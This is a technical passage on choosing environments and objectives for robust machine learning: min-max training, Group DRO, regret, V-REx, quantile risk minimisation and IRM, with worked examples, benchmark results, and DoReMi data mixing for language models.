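When the data drift steadily, past periods don't bracket the next one. Suppose every label is 0 in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 6 in the fourth, and a model can only predict a constant. Min-max training over the four years predicts 3, with a highest risk of 9. In the fifth year the labels are 8 and the risk is 25. A model trained on the fourth year alone predicts 6 and has a risk of 4 in the fifth. The older years move the min-max prediction away from the new labels, so it may be better to drop those years or to retrain more often.

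Seasons are a more favourable case because they recur. If the labels are 0 every winter and 10 every summer, next winter will resemble earlier winters, and the guarantee will cover it as long as the environments are seasons. Splitting the data by calendar year would hide this variation, because every year would have a mean label of 5.

Many datasets have both drift and seasons. To tell them apart, one can train a model on the earliest periods and plot its risk in each later one. A steady climb suggests drift, while a rise and fall with the time of year suggests seasons.

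The window should be short enough for the data to change little within it and long enough to give a stable estimate of the risk. With five years of data, pooling all the Januaries into one environment gives five times as many examples as a single January but hides any drift between the years. A reasonable first choice is a window as long as the time between model updates. If a team retrains every six months, comparing consecutive half-years shows how much the data can change in that time. Consecutive half-years also differ by season, so each one should be compared with the same half of the previous year too.

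### Deployment contexts

Camelyon17 contains about 400,000 images of possibly cancerous tissue from five hospitals. The standard protocol uses three hospitals for training, the fourth for validation and the fifth for testing. Hospitals may differ, for example, in their scanners, tissue preparation and patients. Treating each hospital as an environment makes it unnecessary to know which of these differences matter, but the training data then covers only three combinations of them, and the fifth hospital may combine the same factors in a new way.

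Sensors can supply many more environments. iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, has 245 cameras in its training data and uses different ones for the test. Each camera has its own background, so the training data vary far more than data from three hospitals could. But some cameras may photograph few animals, in which case pooling cameras from the same habitat could give more reliable estimates of risk.

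The context can also be the information available for each case. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they received. The same test on different equipment counts as a different test. Konti and colleagues point out that the share of patients with each combination reflects how often doctors happened to order it and may change with clinical practice.

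If only these shares change, the mixture theorem applies. But doctors may also change whom they test. Suppose a hospital used to order a scan only for patients with symptoms and now orders it for everyone over 50. The group with a scan becomes larger and healthier, so its distribution differs from the one in training and the guarantee does not cover it.

Grouping patients by which tests they had may also produce many rare groups, since five tests allow 31 combinations. Patients with fewer tests can be harder to predict because less is known about them, so the same group may remain the worst however long the model is trained.

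### User groups

The relevant change may also be in who uses a system. The usual variables are language, region, level of activity, and demographic attributes such as age or gender. In CelebA, where the attribute is gender, the smallest group is blond men.

Splitting the training data by language prepares a model for a new mix of languages. Splitting it by region, which often overlaps with language, may also capture differences in prices, laws or climate. Neither split guarantees good performance on a language with no training examples.

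More active people contribute more examples. If one customer writes 500 reviews and 100 others write one each, ERM gives the first customer five times as much weight as all the others together. If the environments are bands of activity, light users form their own band, however few reviews they write. The bands should be based on activity before the period the model has to predict, because otherwise they contain information from the future.

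Zhao notes that broad user groups can hide failures. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. If 80 per cent of the women are under 60 and the model errs on 5 per cent of them, it errs on 30 per cent of the older women, but splitting users only by gender shows the same error rate for both groups. Splitting them by gender, five age bands and ten regions would separate the older women but produce 100 groups, some of them probably very small.

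### Attribute alone, or attribute and label

Groups can be defined by an attribute alone or by an attribute and a label together. The difference is easy to calculate for a dataset that *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes, in which each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green. Shape agrees with the label in 75 per cent of the images in every environment. Colour agrees with it in 80 per cent of images in the first training environment, 90 per cent in the second and only 10 per cent in the test environment. If the two training environments are equally large, two simple models have the following error rates.

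| Part of the data | Model that relies on colour | Model that relies on shape |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 20% | 25% |
| Second training environment | 10% | 25% |
| Red images, and likewise green images | 15% | 25% |
| Images whose colour agrees with the label | 0% | 25% |
| Images whose colour disagrees with the label | 100% | 25% |
| Test environment | 90% | 25% |

Between these two models, min-max training over the two training environments selects the one that relies on colour, because its highest error is 20 per cent and the shape model's is 25 per cent. The mixture theorem still holds, but in every mixture of these environments colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the images. Defining the environments by colour alone leads to the same choice. Only defining them by both colour and label isolates the images on which the colour model fails. The shape model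 then has the lower worst error, and the mixtures cover every level of agreement between colour and label from 0 to 100 per cent.

Splitting the data by attribute alone therefore protects against a change in how common the attribute is, while splitting by attribute and label also protects against a change in how the two are related. If that relation is stable, the added protection may make the model less accurate. For example, when a disease is more common among older patients everywhere, age is a legitimate predictor, but splitting by age and diagnosis prepares the model for a population in which the young are ill as often as the old.

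Crossing also works less well when the label is a quantity. One first has to divide the quantity into ranges, and if it is noisy, the examples with the largest random errors end up in the extreme ranges. Those groups can have a high risk that no model could remove.

### How many environments, and how large

Too few environments provide little variation to learn from. The average inputs of $E$ environments can differ in at most $E-1$ independent directions, so the averages from three hospitals can differ in at most two. The results of Kostin and colleagues showed that shifts in other directions must be assumed. More environments help only if they differ in a relevant way. For example, ten hospitals with the same scanner provide no more information about scanners than one does. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states this condition formally. To identify the predictors with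 a stable relation to the outcome, it requires that adding a spurious predictor introduce an association that differs between environments.

With too many environments, the highest measured error largely reflects noise. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10 per cent in every environment, and a team measures it on 10,000 examples in total.

| Number of environments | Examples in each | Average of the highest observed error |
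|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | About 11% |
| 20 | 500 | About 13% |
| 100 | 100 | About 18% |

In the last row, the team would try to fix a group that is no worse than the others. To detect this problem, it can randomly split each environment's examples into two halves, then find the worst environment using the first halves and again using the second halves. If the two results differ, there may be too many environments or no real difference between them. Merging similar environments then makes the estimates more stable, but hides any differences between the environments that were merged.

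### Uncertain membership

Sometimes the right variable exists but its values are wrong or ambiguous. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reviews work on errors in group labels and describes a case in which Group DRO failed because its groups did not match the shortcut. It reports the earlier work's explanation that each group mixed examples that followed the shortcut with examples that contradicted it. Training could not give more weight to the contradicting examples without also giving more weight to the others.

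The coloured digits show how much annotation error the method can tolerate. If annotators record the wrong colour for a random 10 per cent of the images, the group whose recorded colour disagrees with the label will include some images whose true colour agrees with it. These make up 39 per cent of the group, so the colour model's error there drops from 100 to 61 per cent. The shape model's error is 25 per cent, so it still has the lower worst error. When more than about 35 per cent of the recorded colours are wrong, the colour model has the lower worst error again.

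Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, propose a method called PG-DRO for ambiguous cases, such as a photograph of a bird with both land and water behind it. They replace membership of a single group with probabilities. A separate classifier, which they train on a small set of images with known groups, estimates the probability $q_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. The objective is

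$$\min_f\ \max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig}.$$

If a photograph of a landbird has a loss of 2 and a 0.7 probability of showing a water background, it adds 1.4 to the sum for landbirds on water and 0.6 to the sum for landbirds on land. The second term, which includes a user-chosen constant $C$, raises the score of small groups because their training loss is more likely to be lower than their true risk. It doesn't make a noisy estimate more precise, so a very small group can still determine the maximum.

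On CelebA, PG-DRO reached 89.4 per cent accuracy in the worst group with group labels for only 988 images. Ordinary Group DRO reached 88.7 per cent with labels for 182,637. The difference in accuracy is small compared with the variation between runs.

### Environments inferred from a model's errors

When no suitable variable exists, one can look for environments in the errors of a first model. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, which starts with an ordinary model and splits the data in two so that the relation between the model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible between the parts. A second model then learns to rely on features whose relation to the label is the same in both parts.

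On the coloured digits, the first model relies mainly on colour. The sharpest division separates the images whose colour agrees with the label from the rest. Shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both parts, so the second model learns to use shape. In this dataset the inferred environments differ from each other more than the original ones do, and *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports a higher test accuracy with them. Lin and colleagues got 67.2 per cent with the inferred environments and 66.4 per cent with the original ones, a difference within the margin of error.

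The same procedure would have chosen shape even if colour had been the stable feature. Lin and colleagues show this with a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour agrees with the label in 85 per cent of the images in both training environments, while shape agrees in 80 per cent in the first and 70 per cent in the second. Pooling the two environments and discarding the environment labels gives exactly the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label as in the original dataset, so it is impossible to tell from the pooled data which feature is stable. In both datasets, for example, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75 per cent of the images.

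| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, with inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with the original environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the first model has learned the wrong feature. When this is false, EIIL turns a good model into a bad one. It is also not guaranteed to find the most informative division when the first model uses both stable and unstable features, although it still found useful environments in Waterbirds. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general, because for any pooled data of this kind, another process produces the same distribution from different stable features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for graphs.

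Their remedy is to use additional information $z$ about each example, such as the time or place of recording. A function $\rho(z)$ assigns the example a share in each of $K$ environments. Training searches for the assignment that gives separate predictors for each environment the largest improvement over a shared predictor, and for features that allow no such improvement. The boundaries between periods or regions are therefore learned from the data. Because the assignment depends only on $z$, the method can't construct environments out of individual errors. It still fails if $z$ is not suitably related to the hidden differences.

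No division of the data can help when the shortcut has no exceptions. If every image of a 1 were green and every image of a 0 red, colour would agree with the label in any subset of the images. Weighting couldn't reveal the shortcut, since there would be no exceptions to weight more heavily.

### Learned environment policies

One solution is to create the missing examples, for instance by recolouring the digits. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) presents a method that learns during training how often to apply each alteration. The paper describes the underlying difficulty as circular, because one needs environments to find out which correlations are spurious, but must already know this to define good environments.

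In their method each environment is a transformation of the data with a setting $\gamma$, such as a rotation angle or the strength of the link between colour and label. A policy $\Pi_\phi$ gives the probability of each setting, and training adjusts it along with the model. The version for Group DRO minimises

$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\big[e^{\lambda R_\gamma(f)}\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0).$$

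The first term is a smooth substitute for the maximum and gives high-risk settings more influence as $\lambda$ grows. The second penalises the policy for moving away from an initial distribution $\Pi_0$. The policy minimises the same objective as the model, so it can lower the first term by choosing easy settings more often. Only the penalty limits this, so the choice of $\Pi_0$ and $\beta$ matters.

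Matymov and colleagues also bound the risk when the settings at deployment follow another distribution $G$. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound grows by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,\Pi_\phi)/2}$. If the policy chooses one rotation 20 per cent of the time and deployment uses only that rotation, this term is about 0.90, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

They report better worst-case accuracy than with fixed environments on standard benchmarks, including coloured digits, rotated digits and Waterbirds. A designer can name the shift in each of these beforehand. The method removes the need to choose how strong or frequent each change is, but someone still has to supply transformations that alter the shortcut and leave the label correct.

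### Groups that change during training

Even when a dataset comes with environments, they may not be the best ones for training. Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021) introduced GroupDRO++ in *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization*. The method ignores the given domains and sorts the training images into four clusters based on the model's own features. It trains with Group DRO for 300 steps, then forms new clusters from the updated features. The researchers trained on three domains of each dataset, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested on the fourth.

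| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, given domains | GroupDRO++, re-formed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (styles of image) | 85.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| VLCS (collections of photographs) | 77.5% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| OfficeHome (styles of image) | 66.5% | 66.0% | 67.1% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 46.1% | 43.2% | 47.5% |

The re-formed groups did better than the given domains on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 4.3 points. However, GroupDRO++ also adds a term that balances the weights of groups against the losses of individual images, so relabelling may not account for the whole gain. The improvement over ERM is small on OfficeHome and within the margin of error on TerraIncognita.

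The given environments can also be useful with methods other than min-max training. On Camelyon17's hospital images, GroupDRO++ reached 86.7 per cent, while CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across the given hospitals, reached 92.7 per cent.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by difficulty. Language models try to solve the problems and are rewarded for correct answers. Each time a problem is attempted, the procedure samples eight answers and records whether at least one is correct. It averages these records over recent attempts and uses the result to assign the problem to a bin, such as 0 to 10 per cent or 10 to 20 per cent. Problems move between bins as the model improves, but only after their average has crossed a boundary by a set margin, so that chance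 does not move them back and forth.

One of their methods then gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. It uses the average rather than the total because the total would favour bins that merely contain many problems. Compared with training on all problems equally, the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by a relative 9.7, 13.1 and 9.0 per cent for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

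Difficulty can show where more training might help, but it doesn't describe a change at deployment. The bins also depend on the current model, so a low worst-case risk over these bins is weak evidence of low risk on a fixed set of future problems. The gains are evidence that training used a better order and weighting of the data, and only indirect evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

### Checks and symptoms

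*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) gives two necessary conditions for groups meant to expose a shortcut. Falsity exposure requires the shortcut's relation to the label to vary between groups, and label balance concerns the label proportions. The table adds checks for the other problems above. Most of these checks need only an ERM model and held-out data.

| Check | Symptom of failure |
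|---|---|
| Hold out one environment at a time, or the latest period, and train on the rest. | The worst risk falls in the training environments but not in the one held out. |
| Compare the suspected shortcut's relation to the label across environments. | Min-max training still relies on the shortcut, and the error jumps when the relation changes. |
| Count the examples of each label in every environment. | A constant prediction does well in an environment that has almost only one label. |
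| Find the worst environment in two random halves of the data. | The two halves give different answers. |
| Look for clusters of errors inside each environment. | All environments have similar risks, but a recognisable subgroup does badly. |
| Inspect a sample from the worst environment by hand. | Many examples belong in another environment, or have a wrong label. |
| Train a separate model on the worst environment alone, if it is large enough. | The risk stays high there too, so more weight on it is unlikely to help. |

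## Which quantity to compare across environments

Min-max training minimises the highest value of some quantity across environments. In the objective above, that quantity is the risk, which includes both the error that a better model could avoid and the noise that no model can predict. When environments differ in noise, the noisiest one can have the highest risk even if the model makes more avoidable error in another.

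### When the noisiest environment decides

The effect is easy to see in the two-mean example once the labels are noisy. Let them have mean 0 and variance 1 in environment A, and mean 10 and variance $\sigma_B^2$ in environment B. A constant prediction $c$ then has the risks

$$R_A(c)=c^2+1,\qquad R_B(c)=(10-c)^2+\sigma_B^2.$$

The two risks are equal at $c=(99+\sigma_B^2)/20$. If B's variance is also 1, min-max training predicts 5, as it did without noise. If B's variance is 36, it predicts 6.75. Above a variance of 101, B has the higher risk for every prediction from 0 to 10, so min-max training minimizes the risk in B alone and predicts B's mean, 10. With a variance of 400, moving the prediction from 5 to 10 lowers the risk in B by only 6 per cent, from 425 to 400, while the risk in A rises from 26 to 101.

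Regret removes this distortion. Subtracting the lowest reachable risks, 1 in A and $\sigma_B^2$ in B, leaves regrets of $c^2$ and $(10-c)^2$. The larger regret is smallest at $c = 5$, whatever the noise.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) prove the same point with an even smaller example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. One distribution always produces the value 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its noise variance is 0.25. The model class contains only two predictions, 0.3 and 0.6.

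| Prediction | Risk in the first distribution | Risk in the second | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Comparing raw risks leads to 0.6, which saves 0.03 in the second distribution and costs 0.21 in the first. Comparing regrets leads to 0.3.

The mixture theorem holds for both quantities, but with raw risk its bound can be almost uninformative. In the two-mean example with a variance of 400, the theorem guarantees only that the risk is at most 400, although a risk of 1 is possible in A.

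### Subtracting a baseline

Raw risk, negative reward and regret all fit one formula:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\ \big[R_e(f)-b_e\big].$$

The baseline $b_e$ is zero for raw risk. For negative reward it is the risk of always predicting zero, and for regret it is $\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_e(g)$, the lowest risk in the model class $\mathcal{F}$. Since the baseline doesn't depend on $f$, Freni and colleagues can train their forests on any of the three quantities by changing one constant per environment. That constant affects which environment counts as the worst.

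With squared error, the negative reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f(X))^2]-\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2],$$

which is Meinshausen and Bühlmann's explained variance with the sign reversed. The noise cancels, and the baseline is cheap to estimate because it is just the average squared label. The price is an assumption that zero is a sensible fallback. In the two-mean example, the negative rewards are $c^2$ in A and $c^2-20c$ in B. A's is higher for any positive $c$, so the method predicts 0. If we measured the labels from 10 instead, A would have mean −10 and B mean 0, and the method would predict B's mean. Raw risk and regret don't depend on the zero point. Negative reward therefore suits quantities such as exchange-rate changes, where "no change" is a real forecast, better than temperatures in Celsius.

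Regret replaces the arbitrary fallback with the best model for each environment. If the model class contains every environment's regression function $f^e$, then, as Freni and colleagues show,

$$\max_e \mathrm{Regret}_e(f)=\max_e\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[(f^e(X)-f(X))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no noise, so changing the noise level in any environment leaves the solution unchanged.

But regret can also lead to a bad choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models in two environments. In slightly simplified numbers, the first model has risks of 0 and 1, the second 0.5 and 0.9, and the third 0.51 and 0.4. Minimizing the highest raw risk selects the third model. The highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimizing the highest regret selects the second, even though its risk is only 0.01 lower than the third's in the first environment and 0.5 higher in the other. Agarwal and Zhang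 consider the third model arguably the right choice. Regret favors the second because the first model sets a baseline of zero in the first environment, which neither of the others can approach. They add that this can happen in practice when the best models differ greatly between environments, potentially because of overfitting.

Regret also doesn't count harm that no model can prevent. If a model misdiagnoses a third of the patients who have had only one medical test, and no model could do better with that test alone, its regret for this group is zero. Regret is the right quantity for choosing between models, but a hospital deciding whether to use any of them needs the raw risk. If that risk is high, it may be a reason to order more tests.

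### Estimating the lowest reachable risk

The minimum risk $\min_g R_e(g)$ is unknown, so one has to train a reference model for each environment and use its risk as the baseline. Agarwal and Zhang do this on the training data. Their algorithm then alternates between giving more weight to environments with high regret and refitting the main model to the reweighted data. For $n$ examples, they suggest about $n^2$ rounds to make the optimisation error as small as the statistical error.

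Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, consider this too expensive for large datasets and describe a cheaper recipe with three stages:

1. Train a separate model on each of the $m$ environments for $T$ steps.
2. Estimate the risk of each model on $T$ fresh examples from its environment.
3. Subtract these estimates from the risks and train a shared model on the highest difference.

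This takes $3mT$ examples. If the risks are convex in the model's parameters, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$, which is close to the best possible rate even when the baselines are known. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition.

The baseline can be wrong in either direction. A poorly trained reference model makes it too high, so the environment's regret appears too low and training gives that environment too little weight. Evaluating the reference model on its own training examples instead of held-out data makes the baseline too low. With networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, like those of Sagawa and colleagues, the baseline would then be close to zero in every environment, and regret would be almost the same as raw risk.

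If no baseline is off by more than $\delta$, the worst regret of the selected model is at most $2\delta$ above the lowest achievable. Suppose the reference model in B is poor, so the baseline is 20 too high. Min-max training then equates $c^2$ with $(10-c)^2-20$ and predicts 4 instead of 5, which raises the true regret in B from 25 to 36. The baseline error is likely to be largest in small environments, where the reference model has the fewest examples. If a model trained on all the data has a lower held-out risk there than the environment's own model, its risk is the better baseline.

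Sampling noise is a separate problem. Evaluating the main and reference models on the same examples can reduce it. For example, predicting 5 in B has a true regret of 25. With normal noise of variance 400, estimating this regret from a separate set of 100 examples for each model gives a standard error of about 82. Using the same 100 examples for both reduces the standard error to 20, because most of the noise cancels. Zhang and colleagues use such paired differences in a second algorithm, which trains the reference models and the shared model at the same time.

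Agarwal and Zhang prove a related advantage of regret for squared error and a convex model class. If some model has almost no regret in any environment, the remaining estimation error for regret shrinks like $1/n$, while the error for the worst raw risk can't in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Excess loss and the data for language models

Language models learn from a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books and code, and developers have to choose the share of each. Raw loss is a poor guide because some kinds of text are inherently harder to predict. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, compare the sources, which they call domains, by excess loss instead. Their method has three steps:

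1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO on the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. Record the average weight that each domain receives during training.
3. Use these weights as the domains' shares of the data, and train a large model in the ordinary way.

Excess loss resembles regret, but its baseline comes from one reference model for all domains. If that model is weak in some domain, the excess loss there can be low even when the loss itself is high. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the procedure, each time training the reference model with the domain weights from the previous round.

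They tested the method on The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains, using two small models with 280 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. The share of Pile-CC, a broad collection of web text, rose from 11 to 61 per cent, and the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached the default's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Perplexity fell in every domain, including those whose share had been reduced. Finding the weights took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large model.

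In one of their experiments, the large model did not reach the same average accuracy when they used only the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest domains, or only the negative of the reference model's loss, which favours the easiest.

The gains are weaker evidence for min-max training itself, since the final model uses ordinary training. A 1-billion-parameter proxy trained by Group DRO had higher perplexity in all 22 domains than an ordinary model of the same size. The weights also depended on the proxy's size. The 1-billion-parameter proxy favoured a different web collection, OpenWebText, and its weights helped the large model less. On the GLaM dataset, with only 8 domains, a first round that started from equal shares improved accuracy little. A second round matched the accuracy of shares that developers had tuned on the test tasks.

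DoReMi is a standard baseline in later work. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for training language models, implements all three steps. Other recent papers criticise DoReMi's stability, its computational demands and the choice of domains. In *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes a competing method, DoReMi gave arXiv a share of 25.1 per cent after 1,000 proxy steps and 5.7 per cent after 10,000. With the competing method, arXiv's share stayed between 7.2 and 9.6 per cent. Some drift is expected, because DoReMi averages the weights over the whole run and they vary most at the start.

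*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also presents a competing method. It reports that DoReMi needed over 87 times as much computation and that DoReMi's weights oscillated. It criticises the 61 per cent share for Pile-CC as overfitting to the validation data, but this explanation is doubtful because DoReMi derives its weights from losses on training data.

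*Data Mixing Agent* (2025) points to a different weakness, that most mixing methods use the original data sources as domains. In experiments, Wettig and colleagues got better models by defining the domains differently. Xie and colleagues had themselves suggested that finer domains might help.

### Penalising differences between risks

Instead of correcting the risks for noise, one can try to make them equal. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose V-REx, which minimises

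$$\sum_{e}R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_e(f)\}_e\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ERM with equal weight on each environment, and as $\beta$ grows, equal risk across environments matters more. Equal risk is useful because differences between training environments may become larger in a new one. If the risk is the same in all of them despite their differences, it should change less when those differences grow. Krueger and colleagues also define a min-max version, the extrapolated risk with negative weights from the repeated game above, but found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective. The penalty adds little to training, since it needs only a value for $\beta$ and no reference models.

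The variance penalty can change which feature is selected on the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues constructed in 2019. Min-max training on raw risk selected colour, because its error rates of 20 and 10 per cent in the two training environments are below shape's 25 per cent. Colour's error rates have a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while shape's have a sum of 0.50 and zero variance. V-REx therefore selects shape, which also works in the test environment, if $\beta$ is above 80.

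The penalty is even more sensitive to noise than the maximum. In the two-mean example with a variance of 400 in B, a constant prediction has equal risk in both environments only at 24.95, far above both means. Its risk there is about 624 in each environment, whereas predicting 5 gives 26 and 425. A very large $\beta$ leads to the prediction of 24.95. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish underfitting from inherent noise and may make the predictions equally bad everywhere.

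Using regrets in the variance penalty would solve this problem, but the penalty would then favour colour on the coloured digits. Following colour is the best possible rule in both training environments, so its regret is zero in each, while shape has regrets of 5 and 15 percentage points. The maximum regret also favours colour. V-REx can reject colour only because the raw risks of following colour differ between the environments, and the risks alone don't show whether such a difference comes from noise or from an unstable feature.

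### A quantile instead of the maximum

A third use of the raw risks is to ignore the least likely environments. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that worst-case training tends to be overly conservative because the worst outcome is unlikely in practice. They assume that training and test environments are random draws from one distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ and minimise

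$$q_\alpha(f)=\inf\big\{t:\Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}(R_e(f)\le t)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

The $\alpha$-quantile of the risk is the level that the risk does not exceed in a share $\alpha$ of environments. With $\alpha=1$ it is the worst case, and with $\alpha=0.5$ it is the median. Suppose one model errs on 10 per cent of cases in 19 hospitals and on 50 per cent in the twentieth, while another errs on 20 per cent in all of them. The second model has the lower maximum risk, but the first has the lower 0.9 quantile. Whether the quantile is a better criterion than the maximum here depends on whether a 50 per cent error rate in the twentieth hospital is acceptable.

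Estimating a high quantile requires many environments. For a model fixed in advance, the chance that a new environment has a higher risk than all $m$ observed ones is $1/(m+1)$ if ties are impossible. With three hospitals, this chance is 25 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent requires 19. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the observed risks into a continuous distribution whose tail extends above the highest one. The amount of smoothing is an assumption about how bad unseen environments can be.

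A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the risks, so the quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. On the coloured digits, colour has a mean error of 15 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points, so shape has the lower quantile once the multiple exceeds 2, or $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.977. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the multiple grows without limit and the objective forces the risks to be equal. Quantile training then behaves like V-REx with a large penalty and is similarly sensitive to noise.

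### The same best predictor in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares predictors instead of risks. It splits the model into features $\varphi(x)$ and a classifier $w$ that turns them into a prediction. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, as

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

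The condition means that in every environment, no other classifier on the same features would do better. In the coloured digits, we can code the label and both features as −1 or 1, and predict the label by multiplying one feature by a number. If the feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, the multiplier with the lowest squared error is $2p-1$. For colour, this is 0.6 in the first training environment, 0.8 in the second and −0.8 in the test environment. For shape, it is 0.5 in all three, so only shape meets the condition.

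Solving the constrained problem exactly is hard, so in practice training uses a penalty. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) writes it as

$$\sum_e\Big[R_e(h)+\alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{t}\,R_e(t\cdot h)\big|_{t=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the whole model, $t$ multiplies its output, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the penalty. A nonzero gradient means that scaling the outputs up or down would lower the risk in that environment. If a model multiplies colour by 0.7, a compromise between 0.6 and 0.8, the gradients are 0.14 and −0.14, so the penalty is positive. Multiplying shape by 0.5 gives a gradient of zero in both environments. The noise variance doesn't appear in these gradients, because it adds the same amount to the risk for every $t$. IRM can therefore work when the noise differs between environments, a case where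 V-REx fails.

Agarwal and Zhang interpret IRM as ERM restricted to models with low regret in every environment. This interpretation depends on the baseline used to measure regret. If the baseline is the best model that may use any feature, a classifier based on colour satisfies the restriction perfectly and one based on shape doesn't. IRM favours shape because it compares each classifier only with others that use the same features.

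IRM assumes that suitable features exist. In the two-mean example they don't, and only the prediction 0 meets the condition, which it does trivially because zero times anything is zero. A spurious feature can also meet the condition if its relation to the label happens to be the same in all training environments.

A small penalty does not prove invariance either. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and the ERM solution on the rest. The remaining inputs are so rare that they hardly affect the penalty. But a test environment far from the training ones may consist almost entirely of such inputs, and the model then fails much as ERM does.

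The objectives lead to the following choices in the two examples. The last column gives what each needs apart from the risks themselves.

| Quantity | Prediction if B's variance is 36 | Prediction if B's variance is 400 | Choice on coloured digits | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw risk, maximum | 6.75 | 10 | Colour | None |
| Negative reward, maximum | 0 | 0 | Colour | A meaningful zero |
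| Regret, maximum | 5 | 5 | Colour | A good reference model per environment |
| V-REx, very large $\beta$ | 6.75 | 24.95 | Shape | A value for $\beta$ |
| Quantile, normal fit, $\alpha$ near 1 | 6.75 | 24.95 | Shape | Many environments |
| IRM | 0 | 0 | Shape | Features with a stable relation to the label |

### Worst case or invariance

The second-to-last column reflects a dispute about what training data can justify. Freni and colleagues assume neither a causal structure nor a set of features with a stable relation to the label. Their guarantee holds for any training environments, but without further conditions it covers only mixtures of them. Advocates of invariance object that this excludes the shifts that matter most. For example, no mixture of the two coloured-digit training environments reverses the relation between colour and label.

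Invariance methods could offer more because they are designed to find the causes of the label. If the process that turns causes into labels never changes, a model based on the causes keeps working however the inputs change. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can identify this process, but under strict conditions: the inputs must include all causes of the label, the environments must result from interventions on the inputs, and the label must be equally predictable for every input. For a linear model, their theorem requires three distinct interventions on each input variable, which would mean 180 interventions for the 60 predictors in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's exchange-rate data. Ordinary groupings such as hospitals or years are not controlled interventions.

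In Krueger and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7 per cent accuracy in the test environment and IRM 66.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for Group DRO and 17.1 per cent for ERM. A model given only grey images reached 73.0 per cent. These figures support the case for invariance, but the researchers note that some of them relied on tuning on the test set. When they chose settings using only data from the training environments, V-REx, IRM and ERM all scored about 52 per cent on the DomainBed benchmark suite's version of the task. Choosing settings on validation data from these environments favours reliance on colour for the same reason that training does.

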